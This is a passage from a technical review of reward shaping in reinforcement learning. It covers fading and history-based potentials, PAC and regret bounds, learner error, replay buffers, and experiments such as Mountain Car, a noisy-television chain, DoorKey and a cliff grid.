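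This takes on the order of (κṼ_max/Δ)² left turns, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Ṽ_max is the largest guess and Δ is the shortfall, here 4. With κṼ_max = 20, that is about 25 times a constant. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss over T episodes. Its main term grows with √T and includes only the states the cap cannot rule out. The states it can rule out add a term that grows with log T. In their maze simulations, the method helped much more when half of the maze was irrelevant than when there was a single corridor.

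Unlike the bonus, the cap never fades. It is safe only because it lies above the true value. If κṼ were 8 in a state worth 10, the agent would forever prefer an alternative worth 9. A large κ avoids this but weakens the guidance. Gupta and colleagues found little difference between κ = 1.2 and κ = 1.5, but very large values slowed learning. They also let an algorithm choose among several values of κ during training, based on the returns each achieved. For moderate values, this worked about as well as knowing κ.

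### A second learner without the bonus

A designer can also keep the bonus at full strength and remove it from the result. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) first solves a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms instead of exact positions. It then uses the optimal value of each room as the potential of every position in that room.

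Some methods that fade out or switch off shaping drop Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, that rule gives every unsuccessful episode from the same starting state the same shaped return, whether the agent reached the last room or never left the first. Without the rule, if the potential is 0.8 in the last room and 0.2 in the first, the returns of two such episodes differ by about 0.36 after 50 steps with γ = 0.99. The agent can learn from this difference before it has reached the goal, but the policy that is optimal under the shaped reward may not be optimal for the original task.

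Cipollone and colleagues recover optimality with two learners. The first trains on the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second trains on the same experience with the task reward alone, and the procedure returns its policy. The second learner needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy if the first gives every action a positive probability in every state.

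That condition barely limits how long learning can take. Suppose the first learner picks a random action one time in ten, there are four actions, and the optimal route requires ten moves in a row that differ from its greedy choice. It takes each of those moves with probability 0.025, so it completes the route about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. An off-policy learner can learn the route from separate episodes, but only if the first learner visits the states along it. A badly misleading potential can delay the result almost indefinitely without violating the theorem.

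### Limits, counts and totals

The general bound for a fading bonus guarantees that the gap eventually stays below any given tolerance. The result for the two learners is also a guarantee in the limit, but it applies to the learned policy and doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) describes a PAC guarantee as a measure of how many time steps an algorithm spends not near-optimal, with high probability. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and the guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worse than optimal by more than ε. These steps can come at any time.

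Regret is the sum of the gaps over all episodes so far, and Gupta and colleagues bound this sum. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap shrinks to zero, although single episodes can still have large gaps.

Three invented sequences of gaps show how far apart these measures are:

| Gap in episode k | Eventually below every tolerance? | Episodes with a gap above 0.1 | Regret after T episodes |
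|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | none | 0.05T |
| 1 if k is a square number, otherwise 0 | no | about √T | about √T |
| 1/k | yes | 9 | about log T |

The first agent satisfies a PAC guarantee for ε = 0.1 but never improves. The second has regret of the same order as the main term for UCBVI-Shaped but never stops making large mistakes. A regret bound of order √T therefore doesn't establish eventual approximate optimality.

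*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) introduced Uniform-PAC, which closes this gap by limiting the number of ε-bad episodes for every ε at once. Each tolerance ε then has only finitely many bad episodes, so one of them is the last, and H comes after it. The paper's algorithm was the first with both a PAC guarantee and regret that grows more slowly than T. The framework covers only episodic tasks, and the algorithm stores a table entry for each state, which rules out most large problems.

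The earlier result for history potentials puts a finite bound on the sum of the expected gaps, which also limits the number of bad episodes for every tolerance. But it assumes an agent that always plays the shaped optimum. PAC and regret bounds include the mistakes an agent makes because it is still estimating rewards and transitions, so they are harder to prove and usually much larger.

According to *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016), PAC algorithms often explore so much to meet their guarantees that they earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who proposed such algorithms either seldom reported experiments or tuned the parameters until the guarantee no longer applied.

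### Choosing when to stop

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding the goal in each episode with a bonus, and almost no chance without it. Training is limited to 200 episodes, and once the agent has found the goal, it needs 100 episodes without the bonus to learn the best route. If the bonus ends after 10 episodes, the probability that the agent has found the goal is only 40%. If it ends after 100, the probability is 99.4%, and the agent has exactly the 100 episodes it needs. Ending the bonus after 150 episodes barely raises the probability and leaves only 50 episodes, which is too few to remove the bias that the bonus introduced.

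If the chance per episode is 1%, stopping after 100 episodes gives a probability of 63%, and no stopping point works well within this budget. The right schedule depends on how good the guidance is, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. When Behboudian and colleagues tuned PIES on the four-cell grid, they tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C and found that 5 was best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. These are the ends of the range they tried, so the best values may be more extreme.

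A bonus that fades with visits avoids part of this problem because it stays in place until the agent has collected it. But the designer cannot predict when the bonus will end, and in the infinite television example it never ends.

Changing the shaping changes the problem the agent is trying to solve, and the learner needs time to adapt. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved. The bound 2η/(1 − γ) does not cover this adjustment period, because it applies to a policy that has fully adapted to the current bonus.

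## From the shaped optimum to an actual learner

A learner that has not fully adapted to the current shaping follows a different policy from the shaped optimum. Its learner error, δ, is the shaped optimum's expected shaped return minus the learner's. To relate δ to performance on the task, we need to know how much the shaping term can favour one policy over another.

### Adding the learner's error

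Let D be the largest difference between any two policies' expected shaping totals in an episode. For an exact potential, D is zero. For a history potential that never decreases, with episodes of N steps, D is at most γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h_t)). For a bonus between −η and η, D is at most 2η/(1 − γ). These are the same bounds given earlier for the gap of the shaped optimum.

The learned policy is δ behind the shaped optimum in shaped return, so it is at most δ behind the task's optimal policy. The shaping terms can hide at most another D of lost task return. The same comparison in the other direction gives a lower limit, so

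δ − D ≤ gap of the learned policy ≤ δ + D

Once D has vanished, the gap equals δ, so the unshaped return reaches the optimum only if δ also vanishes. While D is large, a learner can have a large δ and a small gap. An example is the bicycle agent that rides to the goal because it has not yet discovered circling.

The upper limit must use D, not the actual gap of the shaped optimum. In the earlier task where lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0.9, the fourth pull of B raises the potential by 0.0625. The shaped optimum pulls A and has a gap of 0. A learner that pulls B has a shaped return of 0.9625, so its δ is 0.0375. Its gap is 0.1, which exceeds δ by the 0.0625 bonus for B.

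δ can stay large after the shaping ends. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 20 or 0 at random, averaging 10. A shaping bonus of 3 for the first lever shrinks to 0 over 100 pulls. The agent tries the second lever once, receives 0, and from then on pulls whichever lever has the higher estimate. After the hundredth pull, D is 0 and the shaped optimum is to pull the second lever, but the agent keeps pulling the first, so δ and the agent's gap both stay at 9. Occasional random pulls would quickly correct this mistake, but not one about a route of many steps.

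### A perfect potential and a poor start

Even with the best possible potential, a learner can still have a large error. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, with the optimal values V* as the potential. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and, after each move, shifts one entry part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

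With this potential, optimal actions are worth exactly zero and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Yet learning had not converged after 100,000 steps when every entry in the table started at 1, or when every entry started at −1. Starting at 1 makes untried actions look better than optimal ones, so the agent has to try them all, some repeatedly. Starting at −1 means the agent may settle on whichever poor action it tried first. Starting at 0 gave fast convergence but unsteady results for a while, and starting at 0.01 removed the unsteadiness.

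A fixed potential acts on such a table like an addition to the starting values, so Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential instead of changing the table. Adding 1, for example, has the same effect as raising the starting values from −1 to 0. But the potential of terminal states must stay at zero, so the last move of an episode doesn't receive the same correction. Early in training, this can make every ending look attractive or every ending, including the goal, look bad.

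### Estimates that chase a changing reward

When the shaping changes during training, a table entry still contains shaping rewards from versions that no longer apply. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, proved that Q-learning can nevertheless come close to the optimal values in a world that keeps changing. Their definition, in the section *MDPs in Varying Environments*, starts from one fixed base process. The probabilities of the next state may change at every step, but their differences from the base, added up over all next states, must never exceed ε. The theorem, in *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, limits the error that remains in any action value after endless training:

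error ≤ 2γMε/(1 − γ)

M is the difference between the highest and lowest optimal action values in the base process. The proof pairs each move with one the base process would have produced. The two moves lead to different states with probability at most ε, and each mismatch causes an error of at most γM, so the average error is at most γMε. Because estimates build on other estimates, this error can grow by a factor of up to 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, M = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the resulting error is about 2.

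The bound depends on how far the world is from the base, regardless of how fast it changes. The world may change abruptly at every step if it stays near the base, but even a very slow drift violates the condition once it has gone far enough. The theorem also assumes that the average reward for each action stays fixed, whereas shaping changes rewards and leaves transitions alone.

Csáji and Monostori (2008) proved in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that if the reward eventually stays within η of a fixed reward function, the remaining error of Q-learning is at most 4η/(1 − γ)². The fixed reward can be the task reward, and the deviation can be a shaping bonus. If the bonus fades to zero on a schedule, the remaining error is zero, however large the bonus was at first. Changing the shaping is therefore not enough to cause a permanent δ in a learner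 that uses a table. This result requires the learner to keep updating every action in every state, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and it does not bound how long convergence takes.

If the bonus never fades completely, the guarantee for the learner is much weaker than for the shaped optimum. When every action value is within x of the truth, choosing the action with the highest value can lose up to 2x per step, or 2x/(1 − γ) in total. Together with the error above, this gives a gap of up to 8η/(1 − γ)³, compared with 2η/(1 − γ) for the shaped optimum. At γ = 0.99, the first bound is 40,000 times the second.

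Csáji and Monostori give an artificial example in which alternating between two targets drives an estimate away from both. The example alternates two update rules, one with target 1 and the other with target −1. Either rule used alone would make the estimate converge to its target. Each update reduces the estimate's distance from the current target by 10%, but may move the estimate to the other side of that target. Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 1.9, then −3.61, then 5.15, and eventually alternates between roughly −19 and 19.

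Their tests on a learner were milder. In randomly generated 10-by-10 grids, an ordinary step had a cost of 5 and reaching the goal had a cost of −100. Random changes of up to 50 in each cost worsened the average total cost only from −55.5 to −42.7. These changes were new at every step, so they would largely have averaged out, whereas a bonus keeps favouring the same actions.

### A potential that the policy cannot see

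A history potential changes the reward in ways the learner cannot predict. In the theorem of Lidayan and colleagues, the policy sees only the current state, while φ depends on everything observed since training began. Suppose φ counts the distinct states visited so far and γ = 0.99. A first move into an eleventh state earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89. Repeating the move earns 0.99 × 11 − 11 = −0.11. A learner that estimates one value per state and action combines both rewards in its estimate, although only the second still applies.

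Moves that discover nothing also earn less as φ grows, from −0.1 when φ is 10 to −0.9 when it is 90. At any moment this deduction is the same for all such moves. But if the agent last tried an action when φ was 10, its estimate for that action still reflects the smaller deduction, so the action looks better than one tried more recently. That may prompt some useful exploration or just waste time.

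Showing the learner the current value of φ would not solve the problem, because the next rise depends on which states the agent has visited, not on how many. Other potentials depend on the learner's value estimates or stored data. One could in principle include all of these in the state, but Bahrpeyma considers this of little practical use because the state space would be enormous and would differ between learners.

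### Old potentials in stored transitions

Many deep reinforcement-learning systems keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on each one many times. The learner can therefore keep training on a stored discovery's 0.89 bonus long after the move has stopped earning it, so the designer has to decide what to do with old shaping terms in the buffer.

Take γ = 0.9 and a stored move from s to s′. Their potentials were 2 and 3 when the agent made the move, and both have since risen by 4:

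| Treatment of the stored move | Potential of s | Potential of s′ | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both old potentials | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Update only the arrival potential | 2 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Update both potentials | 6 | 7 | 0.3 |

Updating only the arrival potential breaks the cancellation. If every potential has risen by 4, this update adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward for every stored move, so an agent that stays in the episode forever appears to collect an extra 3.6 per step. Going in circles can then be worthwhile again, as it was in the bicycle example.

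Updating both potentials avoids this. Bahrpeyma classifies the result as ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, for which exact invariance holds until the next revision. The theorem on time-varying potentials does not apply, because the resulting rewards are not the ones the agent received at the time. The learner faces a series of shaped problems with the same optimal policies but different action values.

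Keeping both old potentials reproduces the original rewards, but a training batch mixes moves from many stages of training. Suppose φ(s′) was 5 when the agent moved to s′ and has since fallen to 1. The old move still includes a bonus of 0.9 × 5, while the current estimate for s′, learned from recent departures, includes a deduction of only 1. Until the old move leaves the buffer, training on it overvalues going to s′ by 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 3.6.

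Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which discards data that could be reused. The potential must then stay fixed throughout each interval, and returns computed over several steps must not mix two versions of the potential. He found no controlled study comparing these options. Methods that train only on fresh experience avoid the storage problem, but their estimates must still track a changing reward.

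Readers cannalways tell which treatment a published method uses. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 preprint in which Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, retrain it periodically and recompute the stored shaping rewards. They cite the theorem on time-varying potentials as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma argues that their description leaves unclear whether they update one potential or both, and that the theorem does not provide the guarantee in either case.

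### The learner's own estimates as a potential

Since a learner doesn't know V* in advance, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use its current estimates as the potential instead. If V_n(s) is the highest action value in state s after n updates, the potential is wV_n(s), where w is a weight that the designer chooses. Each update becomes

new Q(s, a) = R + γ(1 + w)V_n(s′) − wV_n(s)

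with an average over possible next states s′. An error in the estimate for s′ now has 1 + w times its usual influence, and an error in the estimate for s feeds back into the same state.

For tables, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges if w lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Within this range, each round multiplies the largest error by at most |w| + γ(1 + w), which is less than 1. The values settle at

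Q(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) × w/(1 + w)

where Q* and V* are the optimal values of the task. As with a fixed potential, this leaves the best action unchanged. The final potential is V*(s) × w/(1 + w). (The published theorem omits the factor w here, but the proof includes it.)

The upper limit on w is only about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. A task with two states that always lead to each other shows that no larger limit would work for every task. If the estimate for one state is too high by 1 and the other is too low by 1, each update reverses the signs of the errors and multiplies their size by γ + w(1 + γ). With γ = 0.8, the limit is 0.11. At w = 0.1 the factor is 0.98 and the errors shrink, while at w = 0.2 it is 1.16 and they grow without bound. Larger values of w can work on other tasks. On a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, Adamczyk and colleagues got the fastest convergence at about three times the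 proved limit, with roughly 20% fewer updates than without shaping.

They also added the method to DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and tested weights from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari video games. The best weight overall was about 2, some 400 times the proved limit. With the best weight for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. These per-game results favour the method somewhat, because they use the best of six weights, chosen after the fact from five runs each.

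One of their results suggests why such large weights need not make learning diverge. For a learner that estimates the value of states under its current policy, the method is equivalent to ordinary learning with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + w and the rewards divided by 1 + w. The convergence proof covers full updates, which overshoot at large weights, but a small learning rate allows a larger w. This equivalence does not hold exactly for the action values that DQN learns, so convergence with deep networks has been observed but not proved.

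DQN keeps a second copy of its network that changes more slowly, to steady the learning. Adamczyk and colleagues expected this slower copy to provide the better potential, but the fast-changing network worked far better. Evidently, a potential that changes quickly doesn't always increase the learner error.

### What early training leaves behind

When a bonus ends, the agent starts learning without it from the value estimates the bonus produced. Suppose an agent earned a bonus of 1 per step for standing still, with γ = 0.99, and so values standing still at 100. After the bonus stops, each update with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces this estimate by only 0.1%. If the best alternative has a value of 5, the agent keeps standing still for about 3,000 more updates.

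The agent eventually corrects overestimates like this one because it keeps acting on them. An underestimate can last much longer, because the agent avoids the action that would correct it. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, the wrong starting values spoiled 100,000 steps of training, which suggests how much damage either kind of error can do, although those values did not come from an earlier bonus.

Old estimates can also help. Csáji and Monostori used Q-learning to schedule jobs on 20 resources, such as machines, and changed the problem partway through, for instance by removing a resource or adding a job. Continuing from the outdated values was much more efficient than starting from scratch. The loss of a single resource probably left most of the old values roughly right, which may not be true after the removal of a large bonus.

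Neither experiment used a deep network. Deep networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that long training on one target leaves them less able to learn another. If that happens while a bonus is active, δ may stay large after the bonus ends, even if the agent later collects all the data it needs.

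## Experiments that measured the unshaped return

When an agent trained with shaping does badly at its task, either the shaping favoured a bad policy or the learner failed to find a good one. Measuring both the shaped and the unshaped return helps to tell these apart. The unshaped return is low in both cases, but the shaped return is high in the first and usually low in the second.

### A car rewarded for climbing

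In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and must back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the other. Every time step has a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared three ways of rewarding the car for its horizontal distance from the lowest point, and ran each form of shaping with ten random seeds.

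The first was a plain bonus of four times the distance from the lowest point. The agents climbed further early in training, but then learned to avoid the flag, which raised their shaped return and made them worse at the task. At any distance above 0.25, the bonus exceeds the penalty of 1 per time step, and reaching the flag ends these positive rewards. Lidayan and colleagues note that the result depends on the factor of four. The flag is about 1 unit from the lowest point, so with a factor below 1, every extra step would have a negative shaped reward.

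The second used ten times the distance as a potential over states, set to zero at the end of the episode. These agents did not avoid the flag, but they learned no faster than agents without shaping. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that the penalty for rolling back is the reason. The car has to roll back to gain speed, but rolling from a distance of 0.5 to 0.4 has a shaping reward of 10 × (0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5), or about −1, which doubles the penalty for that step.

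The third was a history potential, equal to ten times the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed so that one lucky climb does not count in full. When this smoothed distance is 0.5, rolling back for a step gives a shaping reward of only −0.05. These agents explored further up the slopes and reached the flag earlier in training than the others, and they did not learn to avoid the flag.

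According to Lidayan and colleagues, this last potential preserves optimality at any scale. That is true in the limit, but until the potential stops rising, the shaped optimum can lose some return, and a larger scale allows a larger loss. At a scale of 10, the loss in discounted return is at most 0.99²⁰⁰ × 10, or about 1.3, equivalent to arriving about four steps late if the quickest drive takes 100 steps. At a scale of 1,000, the bound would be 134. A car that never arrives has a discounted return of about −87, so the bound would rule out nothing until the potential had nearly converged.

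### Curiosity in front of a television

Lidayan and colleagues also built a small version of the noisy television problem. Eight states form a row, with the agent starting at one end and the only task reward at the other. The agent can move left, move right or watch television. Watching in the second or third state moves the agent at random to one of those two states, and watching in any other state has no effect. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning with some random exploration. Each condition had 20 runs, with eight-step episodes and γ = 0.95.

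The Curiosity bonus was η/2 times the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, where η sets the scale. After the agent has made an ordinary move once, the model predicts it correctly and the bonus for that move disappears. The model's prediction for the television continues to be off by one state half the time, so watching earns an average of η/4 per step forever.

When η was 4 or more, the agents reliably learned to watch television. Their shaped return was high, but their task return was close to zero. In the fourth state, they valued going back towards the television more than continuing towards the reward.

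Lidayan and colleagues then replaced the bonus with the two potentials described earlier, one for novel states and one for the accuracy of the prediction model. The agents now found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus and kept going to it. Each potential also worked on its own.

The speed-up may be partly due to the potentials they chose. They set the novelty of the states by hand at 0 for the start, 1 for the next three states and 3 for the last four, so the potential rises in the direction of the reward. Novelty would be a worse guide in a maze with many novel dead ends. The experiment is better evidence that the conversion removes the attraction of the television, since the agent could still watch it.

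### A hundred levers and two arms

In the hundred-lever task described earlier, the only rewarding lever yields 10. Lidayan and colleagues used DQN, with 32 runs for each condition and γ = 0.9. All agents pulled levers at random for the first 20 steps, and the share of random pulls then fell to 5% over the next 100.

In one group, the bonus for variety that kept agents switching away from the right lever was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. By a rough calculation, with natural logarithms and no discounting, pulling the right lever every time earns 10 per step. Rotating through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of about 24 per step, of which 1 is task reward and 23 is bonus.

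The outcome again depends on the scale. One wrong pull in every ten lowers the reward by 1 per step on average and raises the entropy from 0 to about 0.33. This is worthwhile only if the entropy coefficient is above about 3.

A second group received a history potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far. These agents tried more levers than agents that relied on random pulls alone, and they settled on the right one. The shaped reward is a misleading measure of their success because, once an agent has tried all hundred levers, shaping adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 to every pull. The right lever then has a shaped reward of 0, and every other lever has −10.

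This result is weaker evidence for eventual approximate optimality than it may seem. The task never ends, so there is no terminal term and the shaped optimum is exactly optimal from the first step. The runs do show that DQN could handle a reward that kept changing as the count rose.

Lidayan and colleagues' remaining experiment trained whole learning algorithms. A neural network with a memory had ten pulls on two arms, which gave a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, without knowing which was which. An outer algorithm, A2C (advantage actor-critic), adjusted the network over many of these ten-pull episodes so that it would learn better within each one. The experiment used ten seeds and measured regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the better arm. Regret is 0 for always choosing the better arm and 4 for choosing at random.

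Early in training, the networks tried the second arm too often. To discourage this, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the number of pulls of whichever arm had given the first reward. When this count was added as a plain bonus, the networks kept pulling that arm whatever happened next and never reached the lowest regret. If the first pull is random, it lands on the poor arm and gives a reward in one life out of twenty, and staying with that arm for all ten pulls has a regret of 8. When the same count was used as a potential, set to zero after the tenth pull, the networks improved faster than without shaping and still reached the optimal strategy.

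### Advice in grids and on a cart

Behboudian and colleagues measured the number of steps per episode, which tracks the task return in all their tasks. PIES does not change the reward, so it has no separate shaped return. They compared PIES with Sarsa without advice and with the original and corrected versions of the method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which PIES was meant to replace.

| Task | Runs | Advice | Original conversion | Corrected conversion | PIES |
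|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell grid | 50 | bad | never settled on the shortest route | found it | found it |
| Four-cell grid | 50 | good | – | slower than no advice | slightly faster than no advice |
| 20-by-20 grid | 50 | good | faster than no advice | slower than PIES | faster than no advice |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 30 | good | faster than no advice | slower than PIES | faster than no advice |

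The evidence that PIES resists bad advice comes only from a four-cell grid, where an agent without advice also learns within a few episodes. In the two larger tasks the advice was good. In the cart-pole task, for example, it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

Tuning may also explain part of the advantage. Behboudian and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported its best learning curve. On the large grid, plain Sarsa had only a learning rate to tune, with four values. PIES had two learning rates and the length of the fade-out, with four values each, or up to 64 combinations. The best of 64 noisy curves tends to look better than the best of four, even if the methods are equally good.

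### A key, a door and eight rewards

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM, which subtracts the whole bonus at the end of an episode, in a grid world called DoorKey. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal in the far corner. The only task reward is 1 at the goal, and episodes last at most 640 steps. They trained the agent using PPO with a memory layer and gave it a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode, where α sets the scale.

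The plain bonus can make waiting worthwhile. An agent that waits one step in a position it has visited n times gains α/(n + 1) and loses at most 1 − γ by reaching the goal a step later. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting is worthwhile in any position visited up to three times. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent gains at most 0.0025 and loses about 0.007 at the start of a good route, so waiting is not worthwhile.

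Forbes and colleagues later added GRM, which takes back each bonus after a fixed delay (1 or 10 steps in these experiments). The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. "Normalised" versions first subtract a running average from the bonus.

| Reward added | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
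| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

Values near 640 mean that the agent almost never reached the goal. When the plain bonus makes waiting worthwhile, the agent takes about 60 steps to reach the goal with that bonus and about 37 with GRM and a delay of 10. The discounted task returns are roughly 0.73 and 0.83, respectively.

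PBIM and GRM leave the task's optimal policies unchanged in every column, and by construction their discounted shaped return equals the task return, so all the differences between them come from learner error. PBIM without normalisation failed in both harder settings, which Forbes and colleagues attribute to the large deduction at the end. Normalised PBIM reached the goal but took about 14 more steps than GRM with a delay of 10.

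GRM with a delay of 1 and no normalisation failed completely at α = 0.02 but had the shortest route of all at α = 0.025. The theory applies equally to both scales. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the stronger bonus gave a clearer signal, but the difference could also be due to chance. They measured spread across 16 parallel processes, which does not show how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the whole training.

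The exact methods did not always learn faster, either. In the first setting, where the bonus was nearly harmless, the plain bonus was slightly faster, converging in 1.5 million training steps while normalised PBIM took 1.7 million. In the third setting, the plain bonus took 6.1 million steps and normalised PBIM took 1.3 million.

### Two accounts of the same cliff

Forbes and colleagues' second test was on a grid with a cliff along the bottom row between the start and the goal. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, falling off the cliff gives −100, and reaching the goal gives 100. The best route takes 13 moves and has an undiscounted return of 88. The test used tabular Q-learning, with ten runs for each condition.

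The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching states whose features a second network predicts badly. The task is easy without a bonus, so the experiment tested whether the bonus would do harm. Forbes and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and gave the predicting network a very low learning rate, because otherwise the bonus might have shrunk to nothing and left the optimal policy unchanged.

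In their first paper, agents with the plain bonus had not learned to reach the goal after 4,000 episodes. PBIM without normalisation also failed, while normalised PBIM matched the agents without a bonus. In the later paper, training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the share of random actions fell to its minimum after 180 episodes instead of 2,250. Agents with the plain bonus caught up after about 4,000 episodes, so anyone who had stopped at episode 3,000 would probably have reported a permanent failure.

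The two papers' results differ more on a longer cliff, 50 columns wide. In the first, no method learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes, and average returns stayed below −100. PBIM did significantly better than no bonus, but the plain bonus did not. In the second, agents of every kind, including those without a bonus, ended close to the best possible return. The published training settings are the same, so they don't explain the difference. The results on the longer cliff are therefore weak evidence for or against any of the methods.

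On the short cliff, the return during training can also rank policies wrongly. One action in ten was random, so an agent walking along the edge had about a one in four chance of falling off before the goal. A route one row further from the edge takes two more moves but makes a fall much less likely. In the later paper, the methods with higher returns during training had longer final routes. When Forbes and colleagues switched off the random actions, only the agents without a bonus and those with one-step GRM reached 88 in every run.

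### Montezuma's Revenge

Exploration bonuses matter most in games where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance, but researchers have questioned their value there before. Lidayan and colleagues cite an Atari study by Taiga and colleagues (2021), *On bonus-based exploration methods in the arcade learning environment*, as evidence that added rewards can affect performance in counterintuitive ways.

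In later work, Forbes and colleagues tested three conversions that guarantee optimality, PBIM, GRM and PIES, in Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the underlying bonus. The plain bonus is known to distort behaviour in this game by leading agents to seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". The conversions remove the incentive for this habit, but in these tests they also made it harder for the agent to learn, and none scored higher than the plain bonus.

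ADOPS, which corrects the bonus only where it would change the choice of action, scored higher than the plain bonus. This fits the explanation that, throughout training, an agent in such a game needs a bonus whose total depends on its actions. The score does not show that ADOPS reached an optimal policy, because the practical version relies on the learner's own value estimates and one can't calculate an optimality gap without knowing the best achievable score.

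One game is also limited evidence for a general claim. The test of bootstrapped shaping on 40 Atari games, described earlier, had mixed results.

### What a finished curve leaves open

The failures in these experiments support firmer conclusions than the successes. If a policy that watches television has a higher shaped return than any policy that is optimal for the task, then no optimal policy is a shaped optimum at that training step. A single run can establish this, but it cannot show that the bias will last, as the cliff experiment illustrates. In the chain, the bias does last, because watching the noisy television earns the same average bonus for ever.

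A learning curve that climbs to the best task return and stays there is compatible with exact invariance, with eventual approximate optimality, and even with a harmful bonus that the learner has not yet learned to exploit. The number of runs also matters, because a method that fails in a quarter of all runs still has about a 6% chance of succeeding in ten out of ten.

None of the runs shows the training step H from the eventual guarantee, because H depends on the shaped optimum and these curves show learned policies. The Mountain Car experiment that used the greatest distance so far comes closest to testing the theorem on history potentials, because its terminal term can favour one policy over another. But from the first episode onward, that term's effect was at most about four steps. The large improvement during training therefore came from the learner getting better at driving, and any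 narrowing of the shaped optimum's gap would be too small to see.

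## Evaluating a shaped agent on its original objective

An evaluator can measure the learned policy's task return and, if the range of the potential is known, calculate how much of any shortfall could be due to shaping.

### Measuring the frozen policy

Measuring the task return requires stopping all learning updates, running the policy from new starting states and averaging the returns without the shaping term. Averages from the training log are unsuitable because they combine episodes from many versions of the policy.

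A frozen policy chooses actions from states, not rewards, so removing the shaping term normally leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. PIES is an exception because it also uses advice, weighted by ξ, to choose actions. A checkpoint from the middle of the fade-out acts differently once the advice is removed, so the evaluator has to report which value of ξ produced the results. When the agent is itself a learning algorithm, like the network that had ten pulls to find the better of two arms, the evaluator should freeze its weights but let its memory update through all ten pulls, because the test measures learning within those pulls.

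The evaluator should also say whether the tested policy still explores. On the short cliff, agents with higher returns under random exploration took longer routes once exploration stopped. Testing the policy with and without exploration takes little work, and the result for the version that will be used in practice matters most.

The choice between discounted and undiscounted return can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one Mountain Car policy always reaches the flag at step 145, while another reaches it at step 100 half of the time and otherwise runs to the 200-step limit. The first has the better undiscounted return, −145 against −150. With γ = 0.99, the second has the better discounted return, about −75 against −77. Lidayan and colleagues trained on one kind of return and reported the other, so an agent could have improved at what it was trained to do while its reported score fell.

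### Choosing a checkpoint

Training usually leaves a series of saved policies, or checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. The bicycle track from Klassen's lecture slides shows why the shaped return is a bad guide. Suppose an episode allows at most 24 moves and there is no discounting. Four invented checkpoints might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Behaviour | Shaped return | Unshaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
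| 1 | goes back and forth until time runs out | 12 | −24 |
| 2 | rides straight to the goal | 106 | 97 |
| 3 | makes four loops, then finishes | 110 | 89 |
| 4 | makes ten loops, then finishes | 116 | 77 |

The shaped return rises throughout, so choosing by it would select checkpoint 4, although checkpoint 2 performs best on the task. The shaped and original returns both rise between checkpoints 1 and 2, so they can rank early checkpoints the same way and still rank later ones differently.

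The shaped return can also fall when the agent's driving hasn't changed, because steps that set no new record earn less as a history potential grows. In Mountain Car, the undiscounted shaping rewards for 200 such steps total −10 if φ is 5 and −20 if φ is 10.

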